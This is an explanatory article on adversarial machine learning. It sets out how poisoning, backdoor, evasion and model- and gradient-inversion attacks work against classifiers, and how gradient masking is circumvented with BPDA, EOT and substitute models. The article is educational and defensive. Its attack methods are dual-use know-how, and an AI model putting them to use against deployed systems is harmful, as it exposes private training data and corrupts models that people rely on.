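# Gradient masking, adversarial training and differential privacy as defences against data poisoning and inversion attacks

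## The attacks, the three defences and what each defence acts on

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how machine-learning systems learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Some attackers interfere before or during training by adding bad records to the data. Others wait for a finished model and feed it inputs built to cause errors, or try to recover private training data from it. Lists of defences often group gradient masking, adversarial training and differential privacy together. The first two come from research on doctored inputs at test time. Differential privacy has older roots in statistics, where researchers had found that published totals could reveal facts about individuals. Whether any of the three helps against poisoned data or the reconstruction of private records depends on which part of the system it changes.

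### Two gradients

A classifier is a function that maps an input to a label using adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. During training, a loss measures how far the classifier's prediction for each record is from the true label, and the training algorithm shifts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. In *SoK*, a survey of how defences against one risk affect others, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) write this step as θ := θ − ∂C/∂θ, where θ is the weights and C is the cost, the average loss plus a penalty that discourages overfitting. The slope ∂C/∂θ is the parameter gradient.

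A toy spam filter scores each message using the amount of suspicious wording, x₁, and the amount of ordinary wording, x₂. The score is s = 2x₁ − x₂ + b, where b is initially 0, and the filter converts it into a probability of spam, p = 1/(1 + e^−s). A spam message with x = (1, 1.5) has a score of 0.5 and a p of 0.62, so the filter narrowly catches it. The loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the filter gives the correct label, is 0.47.

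That loss has a slope in two different directions:

- With respect to the weights, it is (p − 1) times the input: −0.38 × (1, 1.5), or about (−0.38, −0.57). This is the parameter gradient.
- With respect to the input, it is (p − 1) times the weights: −0.38 × (2, −1), or about (−0.76, 0.38). This is the input gradient.

One full training step subtracts the parameter gradient from the weights and −0.38 from b, which raises the probability of spam to 0.89. A spammer cannot change the weights but can rewrite the message, and the input gradient shows that less suspicious wording and more ordinary wording would lower the score. Reducing the first by 0.2 and increasing the second by 0.2 gives (0.8, 1.7), which lowers the score to −0.1 and gets the message through.

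In this example, the parameter gradient is the record multiplied by a number. The slope for b equals that number, so anyone who sees both can divide the gradient by the slope and recover the record, (1, 1.5), exactly. Deep networks and averaging over many records make this relation less direct. Even then, training follows the parameter gradient and most evasion attacks follow the input gradient, and a defence can alter one without changing the other.

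### What each attacker controls, sees and wants

In an evasion attack, the attacker controls an input at test time and wants the model to misclassify it. The attacker can usually change the input by at most a perturbation radius r (0.2 per feature for the spammer above). The altered input is called an adversarial example. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box if the attacker can submit queries but otherwise has little or no knowledge of it. An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a defence that the attacker knows is in place.

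A data poisoning attacker acts earlier, by adding or altering training records, and may never see the finished model. Availability poisoning is meant to lower accuracy overall. In an early case, attackers sent spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, so that the retrained spam filter began to block real correspondence. Targeted poisoning is meant to change the model's output on a few chosen inputs and leave everything else working. Backdoor poisoning trains the model to output a label the attacker picked whenever a trigger appears, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, and to behave normally otherwise. A backdoor attacker has to control some training data and also put the trigger into inputs at test time, and Vassilev and colleagues note that no other class of attack in the literature needs both. In the harder "clean-label" versions of poisoning, the attacker can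 alter records but someone else assigns the labels.

An attacker can poison the spam filter without needing an input gradient. Suppose the attacker gets the original message, (1, 1.5), into the training data with the label "legitimate". The factor (p − 1) becomes (p − 0), or 0.62, which reverses the training step. After one full step, the probability of spam for that message falls from 0.62 to about 0.10. Real training spreads its steps over thousands of records, so one bad record seldom has this much effect.

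In model inversion, an attacker with no control over training uses the finished model to learn what the training data looked like. The standard case is face recognition, with one class per person. *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2023) describes the basic method, which starts with an image and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the model's confidence in the target person. On its own, this search tends to produce an adversarial example, an image that scores highly but doesn't look like anyone. Later attacks therefore search through the settings of an image generator already trained to produce realistic faces, which keeps the result looking like a face. Vassilev and colleagues use "model inversion" only for recovering a representative of a class and call the recovery of individual records "data reconstruction". In its wider sense, "model inversion" covers both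 when the attacker works from a finished model.

Gradient inversion belongs to collaborative training, usually called federated learning. Several clients, say hospitals, train one model together. Each keeps its own data and sends only parameter updates to a central server, which combines them. The attacker in most studies is the server itself. *Dropout is NOT All You Need to Prevent Gradient Leakage* (2022) sets out the usual assumption: the server is "honest-but-curious", meaning that it follows the protocol but inspects what it receives, and it knows the model, the loss function and the client's gradient g. It then

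1. makes up a random dummy record x′ with a label y′;
2. computes the parameter gradient that this dummy would have produced;
3. adjusts x′ and y′ to shrink the distance between that gradient and g, usually with an added term that favours plausible data, and repeats.

If the two gradients match closely, the dummy record may also closely match the client's record. The attacker wants to recover particular examples from a particular batch, which is a more demanding goal than producing a likeness of a class.

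### What each defence changes

Gradient masking makes the input gradient useless to an attacker but doesn't correct the errors the gradient would have helped the attacker find. For example, the spam filter could round p to 0 or 1 before anyone sees it. The slope of the output would then be zero almost everywhere, so an attacker couldn't use it to decide how to change a message, but the filter would still let the message (0.8, 1.7) through.

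Adversarial training changes the training examples. At each step it replaces a record with the worst perturbed version it can find within radius r and keeps the original label, so the filter would train on (0.8, 1.7) marked as spam. This changes the weights and is meant to make the errors themselves rarer.

Differential privacy limits the influence of any one record on the weights. Changing one training record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small δ. The parameter ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means a tighter limit. DP-SGD, the usual way to train under this limit, clips each example's parameter gradient to a maximum size and adds Gaussian noise.

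Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, classify attacks by direction, with poisoning going from data to model and inversion from model to data. An evasion defence does not necessarily act on either path. The poisoned training step in the spam example uses only the parameter gradient, so hiding the input gradient does not change it. Adversarial training alters the examples but does not check their labels. Given the spam message marked "legitimate", it would train the filter to let through that message and everything within r of it. It might still disrupt poisons that depend on small, finely tuned changes to an image, but experiments are needed to show how much.

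Differential privacy also acts on poisoning, because it limits how much any one record can change the weights, whether that record is clean or poisoned. Vassilev and colleagues observe that a defence against targeted poisoning follows directly from the definition of differential privacy, but they warn that it may reduce accuracy. The limit also becomes weaker as the attacker controls more records.

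A similar argument applies to gradient inversion. The server reads parameter gradients, which masking the input gradients does not hide. A client that trains adversarially sends gradients computed on perturbed records, but each of those records lies within r of the private original. If a perturbation of size r is too small for a person to notice, a server that recovers a perturbed photograph has in effect recovered the original.

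In model inversion, the attacker uses the input gradient to change the input and raise the model's confidence, much as an evasion attacker does. Gradient masking can therefore hinder the search, but it removes nothing from the weights, and the attacker may find another way to search. Adversarial training makes predictions stable close to each input, which is different from limiting how much the model learns about a person's appearance. Differential privacy does limit what the model learns, but its basic guarantee covers one record at a time, and a class representative may draw on dozens of photographs of the same person.

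An evasion defence may still affect privacy or poisoning. Duddu and colleagues argue that a defence effective against one risk can raise or lower exposure to others, and they conjecture that this happens because the defence changes overfitting and the memorisation of training data. Any such side effects may be large, but the defence was not designed to produce them and offers no guarantee about them.

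### Three uses of "gradient masking"

The phrase "gradient masking" has at least three meanings in this literature, and a reader who confuses them will mistake evidence about one kind of defence for evidence about another.

The oldest use of "gradient masking" concerns evasion. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) applied the name to a category of defences for classifiers. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) defines it as a defence that breaks attack algorithms "by making the gradient useless", for instance because it is tiny, noisy or points the wrong way, and adds that a defender can do this unknowingly. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses a related term, "obfuscated gradients", for defences whose construction necessarily causes masking. Without a qualifier, "gradient masking" is best kept for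 the evasion use.

The term "gradient masking" is also used more loosely for defences against model inversion. *DiffMI* (2025), a paper on attacking face recognition, lists it among insufficient defences and argues that an attacker who can query the system needs no gradients. Other defences fit the description but don't carry the name, such as negative label smoothing, which Struppek and colleagues propose. Ordinary training on three classes uses the target (1, 0, 0); with a smoothing factor of −0.3, the target becomes (1.2, −0.1, −0.1), which penalises any confidence in the wrong classes. The model becomes highly confident almost everywhere except near the boundaries between classes. An inversion search can then reach high confidence just across a boundary and stop, far from any real training example. Researchers disagree about whether this protects the data or only misleads one kind of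 search. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) suggests that some inversion defences may only make features harder for a particular optimiser to extract, and compares them to evasion defences that looked strong because the attacks used to test them had failed to optimise.

The third use is literal. In federated learning, a client can set some entries of its update to zero before sending it, and *Random Gradient Masking as a Defensive Measure to Deep Leakage in Federated Learning* (2024) proposes choosing those entries at random. Gradient pruning is similar but zeroes the smallest entries. *CENSOR* (2025) describes Soteria, a defence that protects one layer of the network, as equivalent to a gradient mask on that layer. All of these act on parameter gradients. If the spam filter's client deleted the entry −0.57 from its update, the server could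 still work out x₁ but not x₂. The clients' copies of the model would still have usable input gradients, so masking the update does not protect against evasion, just as masking input gradients does not protect shared updates.

### How researchers score attacks and defences

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the stated goal, so it is hard to interpret without knowing that goal. For a backdoor, it is usually the share of triggered inputs that the model gives the attacker's label. For targeted poisoning, it is usually the share of chosen inputs that the model gets wrong in the way the attacker intended.

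Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. It can overstate but not understate the model's true robustness on those inputs, because a better attack might cause errors that the attacks tried did not.

Reconstruction error measures the distance between a recovered example and the original, such as the average squared difference between pixels. Some papers instead report a similarity score such as SSIM, which compares the structure of two images and is higher when they are more alike. Both measures suit gradient inversion because there is an original to compare against. In model inversion there may be no single original, so Struppek and colleagues pass each reconstruction through a face-recognition network and measure the distance between its features and those of the nearest training photograph.

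They also report attack accuracy, which is the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier assigns to the right person. This classifier stands in for a human judge and is trained on the same private photographs as the model under attack. In one common benchmark, which has 530 people, random guessing would score about 0.2%. A high attack accuracy shows that the classifier can identify people from the reconstructions, but it's possible that none of the reconstructions closely resembles any photograph in the training set.

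## How gradient masking works and why it fails

Papernot and colleagues named gradient masking while testing an attack that needs no gradients from its target. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, the attacker can only send inputs to a remote classifier and read the labels it returns. The attacker uses those labels to train a substitute, a local network that imitates the target, and then follows the substitute's input gradient to build adversarial examples. The target usually misclassifies them too. So if a defender removes the useful gradients from a model, the attacker can still use a substitute to find the directions those gradients would have revealed.

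Defensive distillation was an early example of gradient masking. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. In defensive distillation the defender trains one network, then trains a second on the first one's probabilities, dividing the logits of both by a "temperature" T during training. At test time the defender sets T back to 1, which leaves the second network with unusually large logits. Papernot and colleagues distilled a classifier of handwritten digits at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. Distillation protected against a one-step gradient attack aimed directly at the distilled network. When they ran the same attack on an undistilled substitute and gave the resulting inputs to the distilled network, the attack succeeded at every temperature. They hypothesised that distillation shrinks the gradients close to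 the training points, while the substitute still has gradients of normal size.

### Multiplying the scores by 100

The spam filter illustrates the effect of large logits. Its score s corresponds to the margin between a logit for "spam" and a logit for "legitimate". A spam message with x = (1.5, 1) has a score of 2 and a p of 0.88, so p − 1 is −0.12 and the input gradient is −0.12 × (2, −1), or about (−0.24, 0.12).

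Multiplying every score by 100 leaves every prediction unchanged, because positive scores stay positive and negative ones stay negative. But the score of this message becomes 200, and p − 1 shrinks to about −e^−200, or −1.4 × 10^−87. The weights become 100 times larger, which offsets almost none of that shrinkage. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about 1.4 × 10^−45, so the computer stores the gradient as exactly zero, and an attack that follows the gradient never leaves its starting point. A spammer with r = 0.7 can still send (0.8, 1.7), and the filter still lets it through. A spammer who has a copy of the model can also restore the gradient by dividing the scores by 100.

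Gradient masking can arise unintentionally. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) examined paper-ballot classifiers whose outputs after training were often exactly (1, 0) or (0, 1). Two of the architectures returned zero gradients under attack because of limited arithmetic precision. The attack worked again with a modified loss based on ratios of logit differences, which do not change when all the logits grow by the same factor.

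Rescaling the logits does not always strengthen an attack so much. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined a defence that trains a network to place each class near its own fixed centre and uses the distances to those centres as logits. The largest logit was near 0 and the rest were near −200. Dividing them all by a constant lowered accuracy under attack only from 24% to 18%. The researchers then dropped the softmax loss and pushed each image's features straight towards the centre of another class, which lowered accuracy to less than 0.5%. The softmax loss had been poorly suited to the attack, and the size of the logits was one symptom of this.

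### How a gradient stops being useful

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) groups the defences it examines by what goes wrong with the gradient.

A *shattered* gradient is missing or incorrect, either because the defence includes an operation with no usable slope or because the arithmetic is unstable, as in the scaled spam filter. Thermometer encoding shatters gradients by replacing each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. As the colour value changes gradually, the digits stay the same until one flips abruptly, so the slope is zero except at the flips, where it does not exist.

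A *stochastic* gradient changes from one run to the next because the defence makes random choices at test time. One such defence enlarges a 299×299-pixel image by a random amount, then randomly pads it with zeros to 331×331 pixels. An attacker can use the gradient from one run to work out how to fool the classifier for that size and position, but the next run will probably use different ones.

*Vanishing and exploding* gradients come from very long computations. PixelDefend, for example, uses a generative model trained on natural images to rewrite each image's pixels before classification, making the image more probable under the model. The input gradient is a product of slopes through every step of the rewriting. A product of a thousand factors is about 10^−46 if each factor is 0.9, which is too small for 32-bit arithmetic, and about 10^41 if each is 1.1, which is too large.

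A network can also learn to mask its gradients without jumps, randomness or a long chain of computation. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) put a small denoising network in front of an ordinary image classifier. They froze the classifier and trained only the front end on adversarial examples, for at most one pass through the data and with an extremely small learning rate. The front end was smooth throughout and had a shortcut connection, which designers normally add to help gradients flow. After training, it returned images almost unchanged and barely reduced the classifier's accuracy, but gradient attacks mostly stopped working. Adversarial training with single-step attacks can teach a network to mask its gradients in a similar way, and some evidence suggests that training with differential privacy can too.

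### Four ways round the mask

**Substituting a smooth function.** Computing an input gradient takes a forward pass, which runs the input through the network to get the loss, and a backward pass, which multiplies the slopes from the loss back to the input. In Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), Athalye and colleagues keep the forward pass exact, but on the backward pass they replace the layer that has no useful slope with a smooth function of similar shape. For thermometer encoding, they replaced each jump with a ramp.

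Many defences clean up the input with a function g that changes it only slightly, so g(x) ≈ x. For these, the replacement can be the identity function, whose slope is 1. The attacker computes g(x), takes the classifier's gradient at that point, applies the resulting step to x and repeats. Suppose the spam filter rounded both of its measurements to one decimal place before scoring them. Its true input gradient would be zero almost everywhere, but the gradient without the rounding would still lead from (1, 1.5) to (0.8, 1.7), which rounding leaves unchanged.

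Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. Athalye and colleagues found that the attack worked far less well, or not at all, when it also used the smooth function on the forward pass, presumably because the attacker is then optimising against a different model from the deployed one. They also describe a change of variables for defences that run an optimisation loop on the input. The attacker writes x = h(z), where h produces only inputs that the loop would leave unchanged, and searches over z to avoid differentiating through the loop.

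**Averaging over the randomness.** If a defence applies a random transformation t to the input, the attacker can aim for an input that works on average over t. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))]

In Expectation over Transformation (EOT), the attacker draws k random transformations, computes the gradient for each, averages the gradients, takes a step and draws again. Ten draws per step were enough to defeat stochastic activation pruning, a defence that randomly switches off neurons while the network runs.

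Averaging can also smooth a loss surface that is jagged but not random. The k-Winners-Take-All defence keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, a rule its designers chose to destroy the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues found that changing an input by less than 0.1% could make the loss jump to a new plateau. The gradient was correct on each plateau but did not reflect the jumps. They recovered the overall slope by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the input at every step of the attack.

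**Transferring examples from another model.** The substitute attack of Papernot and colleagues runs as follows:

1. The attacker collects a few inputs of the right kind, such as ten images of each digit.
2. The target labels them, and the attacker trains a substitute on the answers.
3. For each input, the attacker adds a copy shifted in the direction that most changes the substitute's output for that label. This doubles the set and concentrates the new queries where the target's behaviour is still unclear.
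4. After repeating the labelling, training and shifting a few times, the attacker builds adversarial examples on the substitute and submits them.

Starting from 100 images of digits, the attack made 800 queries over three rounds. Adversarial examples from the resulting substitute models fooled a classifier hosted by Amazon 96.19% of the time and one hosted by Google 88.94% of the time. The perturbations were large (r = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1), and neither classifier had a defence.

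How well the attack transfers depends heavily on the substitute model. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually cannot refute a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%. Transfer is strongest when the attacker can build a nearly identical model that is easier to attack, which is simple if the mask can be removed. Boytsov and colleagues attacked the classifier without its front end, then submitted the resulting images to the whole system.

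Robust models, by contrast, can resist black-box attacks. In *RobustBlack* (2024), the best such attack on the strongest defended ImageNet model succeeded only 12.5% of the time, even with a robust substitute. The study also found that, across 1,000 images, the input gradients of robust targets were closer to those of robust substitutes than to those of ordinary ones. A transfer attack from an ordinary network may therefore fail only because the tester picked the wrong substitute.

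An attacker who can see only the model's output probabilities can still estimate the gradient. The attacker measures the loss with one pixel value raised by a small amount α and again with it lowered by α, then divides the difference by 2α. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so one full estimate takes 6,144 queries. Boytsov and colleagues reduce the number of queries on larger images by changing blocks of pixels together. The Square attack also uses only outputs, but it searches at random for changes that raise the loss instead of estimating the gradient.

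Decision-based attacks need only the final label, and the survey *Security and Privacy Issues in Deep Learning* (2018) describes them as more robust to gradient masking. For example, when a message has a score of 200 in the scaled spam filter, its reported probability is exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. Small changes to the message leave the probability at 1, so a gradient estimated from the probabilities would also be zero. An attacker who uses labels can start from any message that gets through the filter and move it towards the spam message, keeping each change only if the message still gets through. This search ends close to the decision boundary, regardless of where the gradient is zero.

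### What happened when researchers re-tested the defences

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, or masking built into the defence. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly. Defense-GAN replaces each image with the nearest one a generative model can produce, and the attack on it succeeded 45% of the time. The other two papers used forms of adversarial training, and the researchers could not get accuracy below what either paper had claimed.

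The obvious remedy was to require adaptive attacks, and by 2020 nearly every new defence paper included some. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen recent defences they selected from three major conferences, using techniques other researchers had already published. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack designed for an older defence without adjusting it to the new one.

Masking explains only some of those thirteen failures. One paper's main attacks stopped after ten steps, probably before they had converged. Another defence was a detector that flagged inputs whose logits changed unusually under noise. Its claimed detection rate was 71.4%, but this fell to zero once the researchers built adversarial examples with logits like those of ordinary images. In other cases the gradient was clearly the problem. A defence based on error-correcting codes took the logarithm of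 a function that already contained an exponential, then another logarithm to compute the loss. These operations changed little in principle but made the gradients numerically unstable, and removing them accounted for most of the attack's success.

The table gives robust accuracy for some of the defences that involved masking. The images come from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, except those for random resizing, which come from the larger ImageNet collection. In every row except *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, r is about 0.031, so each colour value can change by roughly 3% of its range.

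| Defence | Accuracy in the earlier test | Accuracy under the adaptive attack | Who re-tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
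| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| "Ensemble everything everywhere" | 62% | 11% | *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024) |
| Denoising front ends, three models chosen at random | 90.8% | 18.2% | Boytsov and colleagues |

"Ensemble everything everywhere" combines a network's intermediate layers, applied to noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. The defence had seemed convincing partly because attacks on it produced noise that looked to people like the target class, suggesting that its gradients were meaningful. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* showed that the defence could have such gradients without being robust. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, robust accuracy fell from 48% to 14%. These figures are from a corrected version of the paper, after its authors found a bug in the first.

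The last row is a demonstration by the system's builders, who never offered it as a defence. It scored 90.8% on AutoAttack, a standard package of attacks used by RobustBench, a popular ranking of robust models. RobustBench does not accept randomised models, but a researcher can easily run AutoAttack on one, and the package then gives only a warning, which Boytsov and colleagues call easy to miss.

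More recent work has found similar faults in newer designs. Purification by diffusion models adds noise to an image and then removes it in many small steps before classification. *Auto-ART* (2026), which reviews the literature, reports that standard pipelines computed incorrect gradients through those steps, and that a tool called DiffBreak now supplies the correct ones. It also reports that some settings of TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, cause masking and make it look more robust than it is.

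Some defences that might be suspected of gradient masking have held up fairly well against adaptive attacks. *Keep It Real* (2025) studied image compression as a way of removing adversarial changes. One compression model, Hyperprior, masked its gradients and was vulnerable to adaptive attacks, but models trained to produce very realistic images lost only a little accuracy. Against those models, the attack that used the true gradients was usually the strongest or close to it, as expected if the gradients were informative. At the largest radius, r = 16/255, an attack with substituted gradients sometimes did better, so some masking may occur for inputs that far from ordinary images.

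### Checking for masking

Athalye and colleagues list five observations that should make a tester suspicious:

- A single-step attack beats an iterative one. The iterative attack can take the same first step and then improve on it, so if it does worse it has probably become stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one. The white-box attacker has all the same information and more.
- An attack with no limit on r fails to reach 100% success. With no limit, the attacker can turn the image into something else altogether.
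- Random sampling within r finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- Raising r does not raise the success rate.

All of these are signs that an attack has missed errors it should have found. Researchers can misread them even when they are plainly visible. The paper on error-correcting codes plotted accuracy against r and cited the falling curve as evidence against masking. But Tramèr and colleagues noticed that accuracy was still near 40% at r = 0.5. At that radius an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, and no classifier could then correctly label 40% of images from ten classes.

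Passing these checks is much weaker evidence than failing them. Most of them compare one attack with another, so they can't detect masking when all the attacks fail. In the randomised system from Boytsov and colleagues, accuracy was 92.4% under AutoAttack's gradient attacks and fell only to 90.8% when the black-box Square attack was added, so comparing the two would have shown no great advantage for the black-box attack. The front ends had weakened the gradient attacks, and the randomness had weakened the Square attack. An attack that bypassed the front ends reduced accuracy to 18.2%. Testing over a range of radii did expose the masking by the front ends, since accuracy fell too slowly and never reached zero, even at r = 1.

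The test with unlimited r can also mislead, because many attacks begin from a random point within the allowed radius. If that radius covers every possible image, the starting point may already be misclassified, so success at r = 1 shows little about whether the attack can find the errors at r = 0.031.

Authors still treat similar success rates for gradient-based and gradient-free attacks as proof that a defence's robustness is genuine. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) draws this conclusion about its own defence. Similar rates are consistent with genuine robustness, but they could also occur if the defence hinders both kinds of attack for different reasons.

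*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) criticises existing tests for mostly giving a yes or no, and proposes measures of how much masking a network has. These could help a designer notice a problem early, without building an attack for each network. They would not settle whether a model is robust, because that requires showing that no attack within the stated limits works. *Auto-ART* adds that no single procedure yet covers deterministic and randomised models together with systems that take several kinds of input or act as agents.

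### Does masking at least make attacks more expensive?

A defender might still want gradient masking despite these weaknesses, because real attackers often have no access to the weights, and a service can charge for queries, limit them or watch for suspicious patterns. If masking turns an attack that takes a few dozen gradient steps into one that takes thousands of queries, some attackers will presumably give up. The malware study makes this argument. It reports that the Square attack needed an average of 2,847 queries to succeed 24.3% of the time, and that HopSkipJump, a decision-based attack, needed 1,923 to succeed 18.7% of the time.

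In the same study, an attack combining BPDA and EOT succeeded 31.5% of the time with an average of 38 queries. The attacker needs to know the defence and have a model to differentiate, but then gets a higher success rate with a small fraction of the queries. This weakens the argument, because the defence mainly hindered attackers who did not know what it was.

Transfer also reduces the number of queries needed per adversarial example, because the attacker trains the substitute only once. Papernot and colleagues trained substitutes with 800 queries to each service and used them to make 10,000 adversarial examples, which works out to less than a tenth of a query per example. They add that a group of users could split the queries to avoid notice, but they also found that models with more complex inputs took more queries to imitate.

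Athalye and colleagues reject computing time as a measure of robustness. They argue that if two defences are otherwise equally robust, one is not more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. Defenders have also misjudged how much computation an attack would need. The designers of random resizing dismissed a stronger attack over many random patterns as "computationally impossible", and EOT then reduced the defence's accuracy to zero. The attack on k-Winners-Take-All needed more computation, at 20,000 gradients for each of 100 steps, or two million per image, but a determined attacker with a copy of the model can still run it.

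The argument that gradient masking makes attacks harder is more persuasive when a defender applies it to a specific attacker. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) presents a defence against attackers who can read a model's scores but not its weights. The defence distorts the scores so that estimates of the gradient consistently point the wrong way. Averaging many queries removes random noise but not a consistent error, and the defence kept its performance against EOT and a second adaptive attack designed to learn a defence's patterns. According to the paper, these results do not prove that the consistent error was the cause. An attacker who used only labels, or who had the weights, would not rely on the scores. The claim can still be useful to a service that keeps its weights secret and limits queries, provided that the defender states the number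 of queries and does not present the result as robust accuracy against all attackers.

Masking can also make a model less robust. In tests by Athalye and colleagues, adversarial training alone kept 47% accuracy under attack, but only 30% when combined with thermometer encoding. In later tests by Tramèr and colleagues, adversarial training combined with k-Winners-Take-All kept only 0.16%. This can happen when masking defeats the attack used to generate the training examples, because the model then trains on weak adversarial examples.

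## How adversarial training works and what it achieves

Most later work on adversarial training builds on Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote the task as one optimisation problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ r of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the weights, x is an input with label y, L is the loss, E is the average over the data, and δ is the attacker's change to the input. The condition ‖δ‖∞ ≤ r means that no single input value may change by more than r. In the inner maximum, the attacker finds the permitted change that raises the loss most. In the outer minimum, the trainer chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low. With r = 0, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

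If the worst loss on an input were close to zero, no attack within r could succeed on it. But finding the worst loss exactly is too hard for a large network, so the trainer uses an attack that finds a high loss, though not provably the highest. Duddu and colleagues therefore describe the result as empirical robustness without theoretical guarantees. Certified robustness instead requires a proven upper bound on the loss within r.

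### One training step

The usual attack for the inner problem is projected gradient descent (PGD). Despite the name, it climbs the loss here. A training step with PGD goes as follows:

1. **Start.** The trainer takes a batch of images and shifts every value by a random amount of at most r.
2. **Ascend.** The trainer computes the input gradient and moves each value by a fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss.
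3. **Project.** If a value is now more than r from the original, the trainer moves it back to the nearest permitted value. The trainer then repeats the ascent and projection several times.
4. **Update the weights.** The trainer computes the parameter gradient on the final perturbed images, with their original labels, and takes an ordinary step of gradient descent.

Steps 2 and 3 combine into x′ ← Π(x′ + α · sign(∇L)), where x′ is the current perturbed image, ∇L is the input gradient and Π is the projection. For colour images with r = 8/255, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2/255. Without the projection, those steps could move a value by 14/255.

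The trainer builds new perturbations each time an image comes up, because the worst perturbation depends on the model's current weights. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with training on a fixed set of perturbed images, which only encourages a model to fit those exact images.

Step 4 treats the perturbed image as fixed, although a small change in the weights would also change the worst perturbation. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition held for the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained, but the loss on adversarial examples still fell consistently during training.

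They also tested whether PGD was likely to miss much worse perturbations by running it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but the losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies only on gradients. The experiment could not rule out a much worse perturbation that gradient steps seldom reach.

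### A linear example

In a linear classifier, the inner problem has an exact answer. Let the label y be +1 or −1 and let the classifier predict the sign of w·x. The margin y(w·x) is positive when the prediction is correct. A change δ adds y(w·δ) to the margin, so the attacker does the most damage by moving every input value by r in the direction that its weight makes harmful. Each move lowers the margin by r times the size of that weight. The worst margin is therefore

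y(w·x) − r‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

If w = (3, −1), x = (1, 1) and y = 1, the margin is 2 and ‖w‖₁ is 4. At r = 0.25, the attacker changes the input to (0.75, 1.25) and the margin falls to 1. At r = 0.6, the worst input is (0.4, 1.6) and the margin is −0.4, so the classifier gets it wrong.

Suppose the trainer takes one full step with the same kind of loss as the spam filter, leaving out b. An ordinary step on (1, 1) changes the weights to about (3.12, −0.88). This raises the margin to 2.24, but ‖w‖₁ is still 4, so the worst margin at r = 0.6 is still negative, at −0.16. An adversarial step on (0.4, 1.6) instead changes the weights to about (3.24, −0.04). This raises the ordinary margin to 3.20 and lowers ‖w‖₁ to 3.28, so the worst margin is 1.23.

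The adversarial step reduced the second weight almost to zero. That helped with this example, but the second input value might be useful for classifying others. If that value is informative but easy for an attacker to change, adversarial training may lower accuracy on ordinary inputs because the model stops relying on it.

### Why training with a single step can collapse

The linear attacker needed only one step because the slope was the same everywhere. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies the same single step to a neural network, moving every value by r in the direction of the gradient's sign. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) note in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* that this step exactly solves the inner problem for a straight-line approximation of the loss. FGSM takes much less computation than running PGD for every batch.

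At a small radius, the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM and PGD to find similar examples. At a larger radius, training can lower the loss on FGSM examples in two ways. The network can become more robust, or its loss surface can bend so that FGSM's single step lands on a harmless input while worse inputs remain within the radius. In the second case, the training itself has produced gradient masking. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained with FGSM at large radii overfitted to the narrow range of examples it generates and had no robustness against PGD.

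Florian Tramèr and co-authors proposed ensemble adversarial training in 2017. It trains a network partly on adversarial examples generated on other networks, so distortions in the trained network's own loss surface do not weaken those examples. Mądry and colleagues accept that the method is meant to improve resistance to black-box attacks, but say that PGD can reliably find adversarial examples when the attacker has the network's weights.

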